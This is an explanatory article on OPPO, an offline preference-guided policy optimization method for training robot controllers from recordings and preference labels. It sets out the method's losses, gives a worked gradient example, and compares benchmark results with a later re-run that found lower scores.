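# OPPO: Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization

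## What problem was OPPO designed to solve?

Offline Preference-guided Policy Optimization (OPPO) is a machine-learning method for training a controller, such as the software that moves a robot's joints, from a fixed set of recordings and people's judgements about which recordings are better. *Beyond Reward*, by Kang, Shi and colleagues, introduced it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. Earlier methods first turned the judgements into a numerical reward and then trained the controller to collect as much of it as possible, whereas OPPO trains the controller without a separate reward.

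### Learning from a fixed set of recordings

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with choosing actions over time. One standard test problem, which Kang and colleagues used to test OPPO, is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. At each timestep $t$, the hopper is in a state $s_t$ (its joint angles and the speeds of its parts) and the controller picks an action $a_t$ (the torques at the joints). A policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, which is the record of one attempt, and a stretch of a trajectory is a segment. Usually there is also a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number at every step; for the hopper, this is roughly forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright. The return is the sum of the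 rewards over the trajectory. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come.

A policy usually improves through practice, but in offline reinforcement learning the algorithm has only a fixed dataset, and nobody runs the policy until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues, gives medicine as an example, since hospitals have plenty of treatment histories but no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients. One common dataset for the hopper contains a million timesteps from a policy that performs about a third as well as an expert.

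The main difficulty is that the new policy has to outperform the recorded behavior, which means doing something the data contain little evidence about. Levine and colleagues call this distributional shift. Many algorithms train a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and update it using the highest estimate over all possible next actions. Some of those actions never occur in the data, so their estimates are close to guesses. Taking the maximum favors guesses that are too high, and, as *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains, the resulting policy chooses actions for returns they won't produce. For example, a hopper might lean into a posture that no recording contains because its estimated value is too high, an error that one fall would correct if the hopper could practice during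 training.

The problem remains even when every recorded state comes with its optimal action. Levine and colleagues analyse a policy that learns to copy those actions with error rate $\epsilon$. Over $H$ steps, the best possible bound on its number of mistakes grows with $H^2\epsilon$. If the policy could gather new states as it went, and get the optimal action for those too, the bound would grow with $H\epsilon$. For a thousand steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are roughly a thousand mistakes and one mistake. Mistakes compound because a single one puts the hopper in an unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make another. The usual remedies, such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or make the value estimates more pessimistic.

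### Preference labels and the two-step method

So far every recorded step comes with a reward, and somebody has to write the function that produces it. That takes a lot of work, and the function may still not capture what its designer wanted. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaces the reward signal with a person who compares two trajectory segments and picks the better one. In the offline version, the pairs come from the fixed dataset, and each judgement is recorded as a triple $(\tau^i, \tau^j, y)$. The preference label $y$ is 0 if the annotator prefers $\tau^i$, 1 if the annotator prefers $\tau^j$, and 0.5 if the two seem equally good. Researchers often replace the annotator with a scripted teacher, a program that labels the trajectory with the higher true return as the preferred one.

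To get from labels back to a reward, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It treats the probability of preferring one trajectory as a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

$$P[\tau^i \succ \tau^j] = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r_\psi(s^i_t, a^i_t) - \sum_t r_\psi(s^j_t, a^j_t)\Big)$$

Here $r_\psi$ is a neural network with parameters $\psi$, and $\mathrm{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Write $p$ for the model's probability of preferring $\tau^i$, which leaves $1-p$ for $\tau^j$. Training adjusts $\psi$ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled pairs:

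$$L = -\,y\log(1-p) \;-\; (1-y)\log p$$

If the network gives $\tau^i$ a total 2 points higher than $\tau^j$, the model assigns a probability of 0.88 to the annotator preferring $\tau^i$. The loss is 0.13 if the annotator did prefer $\tau^i$ and 2.13 if they preferred $\tau^j$, in which case training pushes the totals towards the opposite order. A label of 0.5 pushes the totals closer together. Only totals enter the formula, so one label doesn't show which moments made a trajectory good, and the network has to learn this from many comparisons.

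The two-step method learns a reward function $r_\psi$, uses it to compute a reward for every step in the dataset, and then runs any offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) introduced an early fully offline version, known as OPAL. It trains several reward networks on the labels collected so far, finds the pairs of segments on which the networks' predictions differ most, and sends those pairs to the annotator. In a small simulated maze, a policy trained with 15 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward for all one million recorded steps. In another test, one author labelled segments of a simulated robot travelling between random points, and the resulting policy circled the area counter-clockwise, a behaviour that appeared in none of the recordings.

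### The case against a separate reward function

Kang and colleagues still object to it, mainly because a reward compresses everything the annotator cared about into one number per step. In the abstract, they say only that the reward "is assumed to be an information bottleneck". In the introduction, they add that they expect this to be a problem in complex tasks, such as non-Markovian ones, where the value of a step depends on what came before it. For example, an annotator might want the hopper to do a double backflip. The same airborne posture occurs in both rotations, and a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, has to be the same each time.

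For the bottleneck, OPPO cites *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about agents with several conflicting objectives. A weighted sum of objectives cannot reach some of the best trade-offs between them, and a single number cannot faithfully represent some orderings, such as "safety first, speed only to break ties". The paper hardly discusses history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) is more relevant. It proves that in some environments there are rankings of trajectories that no Markov reward reproduces. It also gives a simple example of an inexpressible task, which is to always move in the same direction in a grid world, where any of the four directions will do. No Markov reward makes exactly those four policies better than all the others. Such cases are not rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random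 sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions, some of the sets were inexpressible under nearly every condition they tried.

But this limit applies only to Markov rewards, not to all scalar rewards. A reward that depends on the whole history can reproduce any ranking of a finite set of trajectories by giving each trajectory a single reward, equal to its rank, at the last step. Consistent with this, *Preference Transformer* (2023), a two-step method with a history-dependent reward, trained a hopper to do the double backflip using 300 human comparisons, while an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn it. The best evidence for a bottleneck therefore comes from a method that still uses a separate scalar reward.

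Kang and colleagues also warn that a policy may exploit loopholes in a badly calibrated reward. This is plausible, especially offline, because the reward network is unreliable where there are few labels and the value function is unreliable where there is little data. Maximisation tends to favour actions that either one overestimates.

The last objection in the OPPO paper is that a reward function can fit the preference labels and still train a poor policy, because the annotator wants the most preferred trajectory, while policy training maximises discounted reward. For example, the Bradley–Terry model compares undiscounted sums of reward, whereas policy training with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a reward 100 steps ahead only 37% of its full weight. A hopper trajectory that starts slowly and finishes well could therefore score higher than another under the first sum but lower under the second. Discounting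 both sums or neither would remove this particular mismatch.

These objections rest mostly on argument, and the experiments do little to separate them. The experiments compare whole systems, testing OPPO against a policy trained on a learned reward and, with human labels, against IQL trained on Preference Transformer's reward. A win would be evidence for OPPO, but it would not show whether lost information, exploited errors or a mismatched goal had held the other method back. No experiment measures how far a policy exploits a learned reward. The ablation that Kang and colleagues offer as evidence for one-step training stops the labels from shaping OPPO's representation of trajectories, but it does not reintroduce a separate reward.

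The main benchmark is also an odd choice of test for a bottleneck. Its labels come from a scripted teacher that adds up the simulator's own step-by-step reward, so a scalar reward that fits those labels exists by construction. Shin and colleagues had already found that several of these datasets are a weak test of reward learning. When they replaced every reward in the medium-quality hopper data with the dataset average, the trained policy earned a return of 1,193, against 1,152 with the true rewards. Across six kinds of dataset that OPPO's evaluation also uses, for the hopper and for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, uninformative rewards lowered returns by at most about 16%. It is unclear how far this carries over, because their algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, turns into plain imitation when all rewards are zero. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reported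 a very different result on hopper data saved from a policy's own training run. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert, plain imitation scored 27.6, and the paper's method, which uses the rewards, scored 82.7.

### Hindsight information matching

That method belongs to a family that does without value estimates, and OPPO grew out of the same family. Furuta, Matsuo and Gu (2021), in *Generalized Decision Transformer for Offline Hindsight Information Matching*, described what its members have in common. Each has a function $I(\tau)$ that summarises a finished trajectory, for instance by its return or its final state. Each also has a contextual policy, $\pi(a|s,z)$, which picks actions from the state and a context vector $z$. The aim is that running the policy with context $z$ should yield a trajectory whose summary is $z$:

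$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z,\; \tau \sim \pi(\cdot|\cdot,z)}\big[D(I(\tau), z)\big]$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two are. Solving this head-on would mean running the policy over and over. Hindsight offers a way round, because every recorded trajectory is already a perfect example for its own summary: set $z = I(\tau)$ and the mismatch is zero. A recording in which the hopper falls after two metres is a bad example of hopping far and a flawless example of falling after two metres. Training becomes supervised learning. The algorithm computes the summary of each recording, which is its hindsight information, and fits the policy to predict the recorded action from the state and that summary. At run time, somebody supplies the $z$ they would like to see.

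In Decision Transformer, the summary is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, reads a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions and predicts the next action. At run time, the user enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward after it is earned. Goal-conditioned methods use a final state instead of the return, so the user enters the state to reach.

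In both cases, a person chooses the summary beforehand and the target at run time. Both choices are difficult with only preference labels. A final state reveals little about how well a hopper hopped. A return requires rewards during training and again at run time, to subtract from the target. It also requires a sensible target, which people choose by convention. Chen and colleagues suggest an expert-level return, while *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes setting the target above the highest return theoretically possible. Choosing a target is harder still with a reward fitted to preferences, because its scale comes from the logistic function and has no fixed relation to the simulator's units. When Kang and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on a learned reward as a baseline, they gave it the same target returns as the original, which had been trained on true rewards, and this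 may have handicapped the baseline.

The closest earlier solution is Bi-directional Decision Transformer, also by Furuta and colleagues, in which a second transformer reads the whole trajectory and learns its own summary. Users no longer have to define the summary by hand, but they still have to supply a demonstration of the desired behaviour as the target, and a dataset of mediocre recordings with preference labels may not contain one. OPPO is designed to learn two things from the labels, an encoder $I_\theta$ that maps each trajectory to its summary $z$, and a single vector $z^*$, the optimal context, that replaces the target a person would otherwise have to choose.

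## How does OPPO learn a policy without a reward model?

OPPO trains the encoder $I_\theta$, the contextual policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ and the optimal context $z^*$ together. The encoder maps each trajectory to a short vector, called its embedding, and the policy learns to reproduce the trajectory from it. The optimal context has the same length as an embedding but doesn't come from any one trajectory. Training pushes $z^*$ closer to the embeddings of preferred trajectories than to those of the rejected alternatives. After training, the user runs the policy with $z^*$ as its context and no longer needs the encoder.

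### Reconstructing a recording from its embedding

The encoder and the policy are both small transformers with three layers. The encoder follows BERT, in which every position in a sequence can draw on every other, including later ones, which suits a summary made in hindsight. The policy follows GPT, in which each position can draw only on earlier ones, because the policy must act without seeing the future. Kang and colleagues based most of their code on Decision Transformer, but in OPPO $z$ replaces the return-to-go. At run time $z^*$ stays constant, so the program has no rewards to subtract along the way.

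The first loss trains the encoder and the policy to match recordings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HIM}} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D},\; \tau_z \sim \pi(z)}\big[\ell(I_\theta(\tau), I_\theta(\tau_z)) + \ell(\tau, \tau_z)\big], \qquad z = I_\theta(\tau)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $\tau_z$ is the trajectory produced by running the policy with context $z$, and $\ell$ is the mean squared error. The first term is small when $\tau_z$ has the same embedding as the recorded trajectory, and the second is small when the two trajectories agree step by step.

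Taken literally, nobody can compute this loss offline. Both terms need $\tau_z$, and getting it means letting the policy act in the environment. Kang and colleagues argue that the second term is enough in practice, since a policy that reproduces a recording also reproduces its embedding. That term has a substitute that needs no environment. The policy receives the recorded states along with the embedding and predicts the recorded actions, so the loss comes down to roughly

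$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_t \big\| a_t - \hat{a}_t \big\|^2$$

where $\hat{a}_t$ is the policy's prediction from $z$, the states up to step $t$ and the actions before it. Decision Transformer trains its policy in the same way. Chen and colleagues found no benefit there from predicting the states or returns as well.

This is ordinary imitation with one extra input. The prediction error also flows back through $z$ into the encoder, which learns to store information that helps predict the actions. For example, some recordings might show a hopper taking long, low hops, while others show short, high ones. Both kinds of hop may start from the same state, where a policy that sees only the state can at best average their actions. If $z$ separates the two styles, the policy can reproduce either. The Bi-directional Decision Transformer of Furuta and colleagues, which OPPO's encoder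 and policy resemble, learns from this prediction error alone, but the error contains no information about which style people like.

The substitute is also weaker than the original loss. A policy can predict actions well on recorded states and still drift away from the recording when it acts on its own, because small errors compound. It can also learn to ignore $z$ wherever the recent states and actions are enough to predict the next action. *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem. Its method, CAMP, is built partly on OPPO's code and generates trajectories with a diffusion model, a network that starts from noise and removes it step by step. Such models often disregarded the embedding they were conditioned on, so CAMP adds a loss term, with no equivalent in OPPO, that strengthens the statistical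 link between embedding and trajectory.

### Comparing each trajectory with an imagined best one

The labels enter through a second loss. Kang and colleagues assume that people judge a pair of trajectories in two stages. They first compare each trajectory with an imagined best one, $\tau^*$, and then prefer whichever comes closer to it. In the space of embeddings, $z^*$ stands for $\tau^*$, and closeness is ordinary Euclidean distance. The simplest loss that expresses this is

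$$\min_{z^*,\, I_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\|z^* - z^+\| - \|z^* - z^-\|\big]$$

where $z^+$ is the embedding of the preferred trajectory and $z^-$ that of the other.

They describe the assumption as close to regret. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed using regret instead of total reward to model preferences. A segment's regret measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two segments that a total-reward model is equally likely to prefer. One is optimal, with a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret model favours the optimal one. Knox and colleagues found that regret described real people's preferences better than total reward did.

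That supports the general idea of comparing behaviour with an optimum. It supports OPPO's version less strongly, because regret compares each action with the best one available in that situation, whereas OPPO measures every trajectory's distance from one fixed point. The main benchmark doesn't test the assumption either, since its scripted teacher compares total rewards.

The simple loss also has no lower limit, because the encoder can keep reducing it by pushing the less preferred embeddings further away. OPPO therefore uses a triplet loss, a standard tool for learning embeddings:

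$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\|z^* - z^+\| - \|z^* - z^-\| + m,\; 0)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is 1. Once $z^-$ is at least 1 further from $z^*$ than $z^+$ is, the loss for that pair is zero and the pair no longer affects training. Kang and colleagues say only that this makes preference modelling more robust. Yu and colleagues explain that they added a triplet loss to CAMP because their first loss let the distance to the less preferred embeddings grow without limit.

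A triplet loss usually measures both distances from an anchor that is itself a training example. According to the explainer *Triplet Loss*, the aim is to put examples in the right order around the anchor, and their absolute distances matter little. OPPO instead uses one learned anchor, $z^*$, for every pair, but absolute distances matter just as little.

### The training loop

The full loss is a weighted sum of the two losses and a penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$, on the length of the embeddings:

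$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HIM}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PM}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$$

On one HalfCheetah dataset, both weights are half as large. Kang and colleagues don't give the penalty's exact formula, but it is probably meant to fix the scale of the embeddings. Without it, the encoder could meet the margin just by scaling up all the embeddings and $z^*$, since doubling them doubles every gap.

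The published algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of trajectories from the whole dataset, whether or not they have labels.
2. Encode them, predict their actions, and update the encoder and the policy with the matching loss.
3. Draw a batch of labelled pairs.
4. Encode both trajectories in each pair, and update the encoder and $z^*$ with the preference loss.

The policy therefore still learns how to act from unlabelled recordings, while the labels shape the embedding space used to condition it. Kang and colleagues expect the two kinds of update to help each other, because a better $z^*$ directs the encoder towards features that matter to the annotator, which in turn makes $z^*$ easier to find.

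The paper's appendix describes step 2 differently, with the matching phase using the weighted sum of all three losses. The preference loss therefore applies in both phases, and the program needs labelled pairs before step 3, where the algorithm first samples them. Someone who reimplemented OPPO from the algorithm alone would give the labels less influence and leave out the length penalty.

The paper is also unclear about step 4. The text says that the encoder and $z^*$ are updated alternately to keep learning stable, but the algorithm updates both on the same batch. The difference could matter, because when Yu and colleagues optimised CAMP's encoder and optimum at the same time, training was unstable and ended in a trivial solution. They now hold one fixed while they update the other.

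An embedding has 16 dimensions, or 8 for HalfCheetah. Training takes 100,000 gradient steps with batches of 64 and, in the main experiments, uses 50,000 preference labels. The learning rate for the two networks rises linearly to 0.0001 throughout training, while the rate for $z^*$ is usually 0.001. CAMP also uses 16 dimensions. On ten robot-arm tasks, its performance fell sharply with one dimension and also dropped with 64, although it would be hard to distinguish ten tasks with a single number anyway.

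The transformers have a window of 20 steps, while a hopper episode can last 1,000, and the paper doesn't explain how the encoder handles a whole episode. If each embedding reflects only 20 steps of history, that would limit OPPO's advantage on tasks like the double backflip.

### One update by hand

To see how the preference loss moves $z^*$, suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional and the encoder is fixed, with $z^* = (0, 0)$, $z^+ = (3, 4)$ and $z^- = (0, 5.5)$. The distance from $z^*$ is 5 to $z^+$ and 5.5 to $z^-$. The preferred trajectory is already closer, but only by 0.5, so the loss is $5 - 5.5 + 1 = 0.5$.

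The gradient with respect to $z^*$ is the difference between two vectors of length 1:

$$\frac{z^* - z^+}{\|z^* - z^+\|} - \frac{z^* - z^-}{\|z^* - z^-\|} = (-0.6, -0.8) - (0, -1) = (-0.6,\; 0.2)$$

Training moves against the gradient. A step of size 1, much larger than any used in practice, takes $z^*$ to $(0.6, -0.2)$. The distances become about 4.84 and 5.73, and the loss falls to about 0.11. $z^*$ has moved away from both embeddings vertically, because the push from $z^-$ is stronger than the pull from $z^+$ in that direction.

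The full algorithm also updates the encoder, which can reduce the loss substantially. If $z^*$ stayed at the origin and the two embeddings could each move freely by 1, $z^+$ would move in to a distance of 4 and $z^-$ out to 6.5, and the loss would be zero.

The loss probably often penalizes pairs that are already in the right order. On one hopper dataset, all the trajectories lie between 12.4 and 16.4 from $z^*$, so no more than four of them can be spaced a full margin apart, and the loss keeps pushing on many correctly ordered pairs. It also requires the same gap for a slight preference as for an overwhelming one.

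### What happens to ties

The formulas imply that a tie teaches OPPO nothing. Kang and colleagues define the two embeddings by mixing the trajectories according to the label:

$$z^+ = I_\theta\big(y\tau^j + (1-y)\tau^i\big), \qquad z^- = I_\theta\big(y\tau^i + (1-y)\tau^j\big)$$

With $y = 0$ or $y = 1$, the two expressions pick out the preferred trajectory and the other one. With $y = 0.5$, both give the embedding of the same average trajectory, so the distances cancel. The loss then equals the margin wherever $z^*$ is, so the gradient is zero.

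Two trajectories judged equally good should lie about equally far from $z^*$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses this information by pulling their total rewards together. OPPO's omission of ties probably makes little difference with a scripted teacher, because two returns will rarely be exactly equal, but human annotators may judge many pairs to be equally good.

### How far is the optimal context from the data?

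The formulas also don't keep $z^*$ near the embeddings on which the policy trained, because the preference loss depends only on the difference between two distances. In the worked example, the loss is zero when $z^*$ is exactly on $z^+$, but also when it is at $(100, 0)$, where the distances are about 97.1 and 100.2. The length penalty applies to the encoder's outputs, which don't include $z^*$. Weight decay shrinks $z^*$ slightly at every step, but at the usual settings it would remove only a percent or two over a whole run.

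The distance between $z^*$ and the recordings' embeddings matters because the policy was trained only with those embeddings. A distant $z^*$ would reintroduce distributional shift, this time through an unfamiliar context rather than an unfamiliar action. But some distance may be necessary, because if every recording is mediocre, a vector that represents excellent behaviour has to lie away from their embeddings.

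Kang and colleagues report the distance from $z^*$ to the recorded trajectories and to the embedding of an expert trajectory, which stands in for the true optimum. Their datasets cover the hopper, HalfCheetah and a two-legged walker. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data come from that policy's training run, and "medium-expert" data combine trajectories from a mediocre policy and an expert one.

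| Dataset | Nearest recording | Median | Farthest recording | Expert trajectory | Recordings farther away than the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 12.4 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 97.9% |
| Hopper medium | 13.2 | 14.8 | 17.2 | 15.5 | 30.1% |
| Hopper medium-replay | 12.1 | 14.0 | 16.5 | 13.3 | 72.0% |
| Walker medium-expert | 12.6 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 13.2 | 71.2% |
| Walker medium | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.8 | 12.9 | 74.1% |
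| Walker medium-replay | 10.9 | 13.1 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 6.7% |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 10.3 | 12.4 | 13.9 | 10.4 | 99.7% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 79.9% |

On seven of the nine datasets, the distance from $z^*$ to the nearest recording is more than 70% of the distance to the farthest. If $z^*$ sat among the best recordings, the nearest distance should be much smaller. But these distances don't show whether $z^*$ lies outside the data, because it could be far off to one side or in an empty region surrounded by embeddings. The paper does not report how far the recordings lie from one another, so we can't tell how unusual a gap of 12.4 is.

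Kang and colleagues support their claim that $z^*$ is well placed mainly with t-SNE plots, which flatten many dimensions into two. Trajectories with high returns tend to cluster near the expert's embedding, and $z^*$ appears close by. But t-SNE mostly preserves which points are neighbours and distorts how far apart they are, so an isolated point can appear right beside its nearest neighbours. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the plots also depend on t-SNE's settings, so they added the distances, which they conclude confirm the plots.

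On Hopper medium-expert and two of the HalfCheetah datasets, the expert trajectory is closer to $z^*$ than almost every recording. But about 70% of the recordings are closer than the expert on Hopper medium, and about 93% are on Walker medium-replay. These last two results may not mean that $z^*$ is wrong. Neither dataset contains expert behaviour, so the encoder may have put the expert trajectory in the wrong place.

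CAMP's loss for the optimum would limit how far it moves from the preferred trajectories. Yu and colleagues represent each embedding, and the optimum, as a probability distribution. Alongside the triplet loss, they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the preferred embeddings and the optimum, which measures how much the distributions differ. This term keeps growing as the optimum moves away, even when every pair is ordered correctly. Kang and colleagues mention a distribution for $z^*$ as an alternative, but their experiments use a single point.

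## How well does OPPO perform, and do its results hold up in other tests?

Kang and colleagues report that OPPO, which learns only from preference labels, performs about as well as a Decision Transformer that learns from the true rewards. Three other groups got much lower scores with OPPO, one of them on the same datasets. All three were comparing it with their own methods, so they had less reason to tune it carefully.

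### The D4RL results

Kang and colleagues mainly tested OPPO on D4RL, a public collection of recordings for offline reinforcement learning, using its medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. The medium-replay datasets, which include the agent's early failures, have between 25,000 and 400,000 timesteps, and the others have one or two million.

For each dataset, a scripted teacher supplied 50,000 preference labels. A person taking ten seconds per comparison would need about 139 hours to label that many. Scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. Each original score is the average of three complete training runs that differ only in their random seed, and the ± figures give the spread. The last column comes from a later re-run by Yu and colleagues, with five seeds.

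| Dataset | OPPO, original | Decision Transformer, true reward | Decision Transformer, learned reward | OPPO, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 108.0 ± 5.1 | 111.0 ± 0.5 | 95.6 ± 27.3 | 99.5 ± 23.5 |
| Hopper medium | 86.3 ± 3.2 | 76.6 ± 3.9 | 73.3 ± 3.0 | 48.7 ± 4.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 88.9 ± 2.3 | 87.8 ± 4.7 | 72.5 ± 22.2 | 29.7 ± 17.1 |
| Walker medium-expert | 105.0 ± 2.4 | 109.2 ± 0.3 | 109.7 ± 0.1 | 97.8 ± 19.1 |
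| Walker medium | 85.0 ± 2.9 | 80.9 ± 3.1 | 81.1 ± 2.1 | 71.5 ± 5.8 |
| Walker medium-replay | 71.7 ± 4.4 | 79.6 ± 3.1 | 80.4 ± 4.4 | 19.7 ± 10.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 89.6 ± 0.8 | 86.8 ± 1.3 | 88.4 ± 0.7 | 89.6 ± 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 43.4 ± 0.2 | 43.4 ± 0.1 | 43.2 ± 0.2 | 42.5 ± 0.2 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.8 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.3 | 38.8 ± 0.3 | 33.6 ± 2.4 |
| Total | 717.7 | 714.5 | 683.0 | 532.6 |

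In the original results, OPPO's total score is 3.2 points higher than the Decision Transformer's with true rewards. The two are effectively tied, since the score on a single dataset often varies by more than that between seeds. Matching the Decision Transformer is still a good result for a method that uses no rewards.

The Decision Transformer with a learned reward is the more important comparison, because it is the kind of two-step method OPPO is meant to improve on. OPPO leads it by 34.7 points in total. The lead comes from the hopper, where OPPO is 41.8 points ahead, while it is 2.4 ahead on HalfCheetah and 9.5 behind on Walker. Two of the three hopper gaps are hard to interpret because the baseline's scores vary so much between seeds. With only three seeds, one failed run could explain the whole gap on medium-expert or on medium-replay. OPPO's clearest lead is on hopper medium, where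 it scores 86.3 to the baseline's 73.3.

OPPO also beats CQL trained with true rewards, by 717.7 to 575.2, but this lead deserves little weight. Kang and colleagues name the papers they took their IQL and plain imitation scores from, but give no source for the CQL scores. About 60% of the gap comes from the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, where CQL scores 48.6 and 26.7. IQL, which also learns a value function from true rewards, scores 94.7 and 73.9 on the same data. IQL's total of 692.4 is probably a better guide to what such methods can do.

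### What the context, the encoder and the labels contribute

The policy accepts any embedding as its context, so Kang and colleagues also tested it with the embeddings of the best and worst recordings in each dataset. It performed best with the learned context, $z^*$, totaling 717.7, compared with 581.9 for the best recordings and 448.9 for the worst.

They also conclude that OPPO's policy generally outperforms the recordings themselves, which doesn't follow. The experiment measures the policy's score when it is given a recording's embedding, which can be far below the recording's own score. Half of the HalfCheetah medium-expert data comes from an expert, so the best recording should score near 100. The policy scored 48.3 with that recording's embedding as context. Part of the advantage of $z^*$ may therefore come from the policy's failure to reproduce good recordings.

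In another test, the preference loss no longer updated the encoder, so the labels could only change $z^*$. The total score fell to 679.8, about the same as the two-step baseline's. The hopper again accounts for most of the drop, about 32 of the 38 points, while the HalfCheetah scores hardly changed and Walker medium-expert rose from 105.0 to 108.8. On eight of the nine datasets, the t-SNE plots no longer showed clusters of good and bad recordings. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this did little harm to performance, and they credit the preference loss with finding a useful $z^*$ even in a disordered space. It is also possible that several of these datasets don't require a good context.

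The paper varied the number of labels only on the hopper. OPPO's total score over the three hopper datasets was 283.1 with 50,000 labels, 254.2 with 1,000 and 250.9 with 500. The paper calls these results robust, which is fair for medium-expert, where the score never dropped below 102.9. But the medium-replay score fell from 88.9 with 50,000 labels to 60.4 with 1,000. It averaged 68.5 with 500, but with a spread of ±22.8, so the apparent recovery is probably noise.

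### Results with human labels

For a more realistic test, Kang and colleagues used human labels released with Preference Transformer and compared OPPO with IQL trained on Preference Transformer's learned reward. On four Hopper and Walker datasets, OPPO's total score was 382.2 and the baseline's was 334.9. On four datasets of a simulated robot arm that lifts an object or moves a can, the totals were 355.3 for OPPO and 298.7 for the baseline.

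Most of each lead comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, where OPPO scored 107.8 and the baseline 69.0. That gap makes up 38.8 points of the 47.3-point total lead on the walking and hopping tasks. The baseline's spread on this dataset was ±33.9, and IQL with the true rewards was just as erratic, at 73.6 ± 41.5. Kang and colleagues quote a score of 91.5 for IQL with true rewards on the same dataset in their main D4RL comparison, and Yu and colleagues measured 107.4. If the baseline had matched OPPO on this dataset, the total lead would have been 8.5 points.

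On the robot arm, OPPO's largest lead was in moving the can with recordings from several operators of mixed skill, where it scored 86.7 and the baseline 50.5. That gap accounts for nearly two-thirds of its total lead on the robot arm. OPPO also won by 11.9 points on lifting with mixed-skill recordings. With recordings from one skilled operator, the gaps on the two tasks were 2.9 and 5.6 points. This pattern makes sense because preference labels should help most when the recordings vary in quality, but it is based on only two datasets and three seeds.

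One of the human-label results is hard to reconcile with the scripted ones. On Hopper medium-replay, OPPO scored 93.1 with human labels, above the 88.9 it reached with 50,000 scripted labels and far above the 60.4 with 1,000. Kang and colleagues don't say how many human labels they used, but it may have been hundreds, since Preference Transformer's backflip experiment needed only 300. Perhaps people's judgements are more informative than the scripted teacher's, but OPPO's performance on this dataset may also be less stable than the small spreads suggest.

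### The re-run on the same datasets

Yu and colleagues ran the official OPPO code with its default settings, as a baseline for their own method, CAMP. OPPO averaged 59.2 across the nine datasets, compared with 79.7 in the original paper. Three datasets account for 80% of the difference. The score fell from 88.9 to 29.7 on Hopper medium-replay, from 71.7 to 19.7 on Walker medium-replay, and from 86.3 to 48.7 on Hopper medium.

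With the original scores, OPPO would beat every other preference-based method in the comparison, including CAMP, which averaged 71.6. With the re-run scores, it comes last among them, behind Preference Transformer at 65.7 and OPRL, a two-step method with several reward networks, at 61.4. It still beats plain imitation on average, by 59.2 to 50.4. But on five of the nine datasets, including both medium-replay sets whose scores fell so far, it scored slightly below imitation, so the preference labels seem not to have helped there.

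Yu and colleagues speculate that OPPO is sensitive to the random seed. Their numbers make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a set of $n$ values, none can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the best of the five re-run seeds on Hopper medium scored at most

$$48.7 + 2 \times 4.2 \approx 57$$

and the worst of the three original seeds scored at least

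$$86.3 - \sqrt{2} \times 3.2 \approx 82.$$

A gap of 25 points between the best new run and the worst old one suggests a systematic difference. The two groups may have used different settings or different versions of the code or data, or measured the score at different points in training. Kang and colleagues don't say whether they evaluated the final policy or the best one from training, and choosing the best would raise the scores.

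### Why D4RL is a weak test of preference learning

Even if the original scores are right, many D4RL datasets are poor tests of how well a method learns preferences. Shin and colleagues tested four common offline algorithms across D4RL and found that on many datasets, as with their hopper policy, uninformative rewards worked as well as true ones. When the data came only from an expert, the algorithms often reached expert performance without any useful reward, because many of them work much like imitation learning. Uninformative rewards hurt performance badly when the data were random or covered many tasks, such as reaching different goals in a maze. For their own experiments, they kept only datasets on which such rewards reduced performance by more than 25%.

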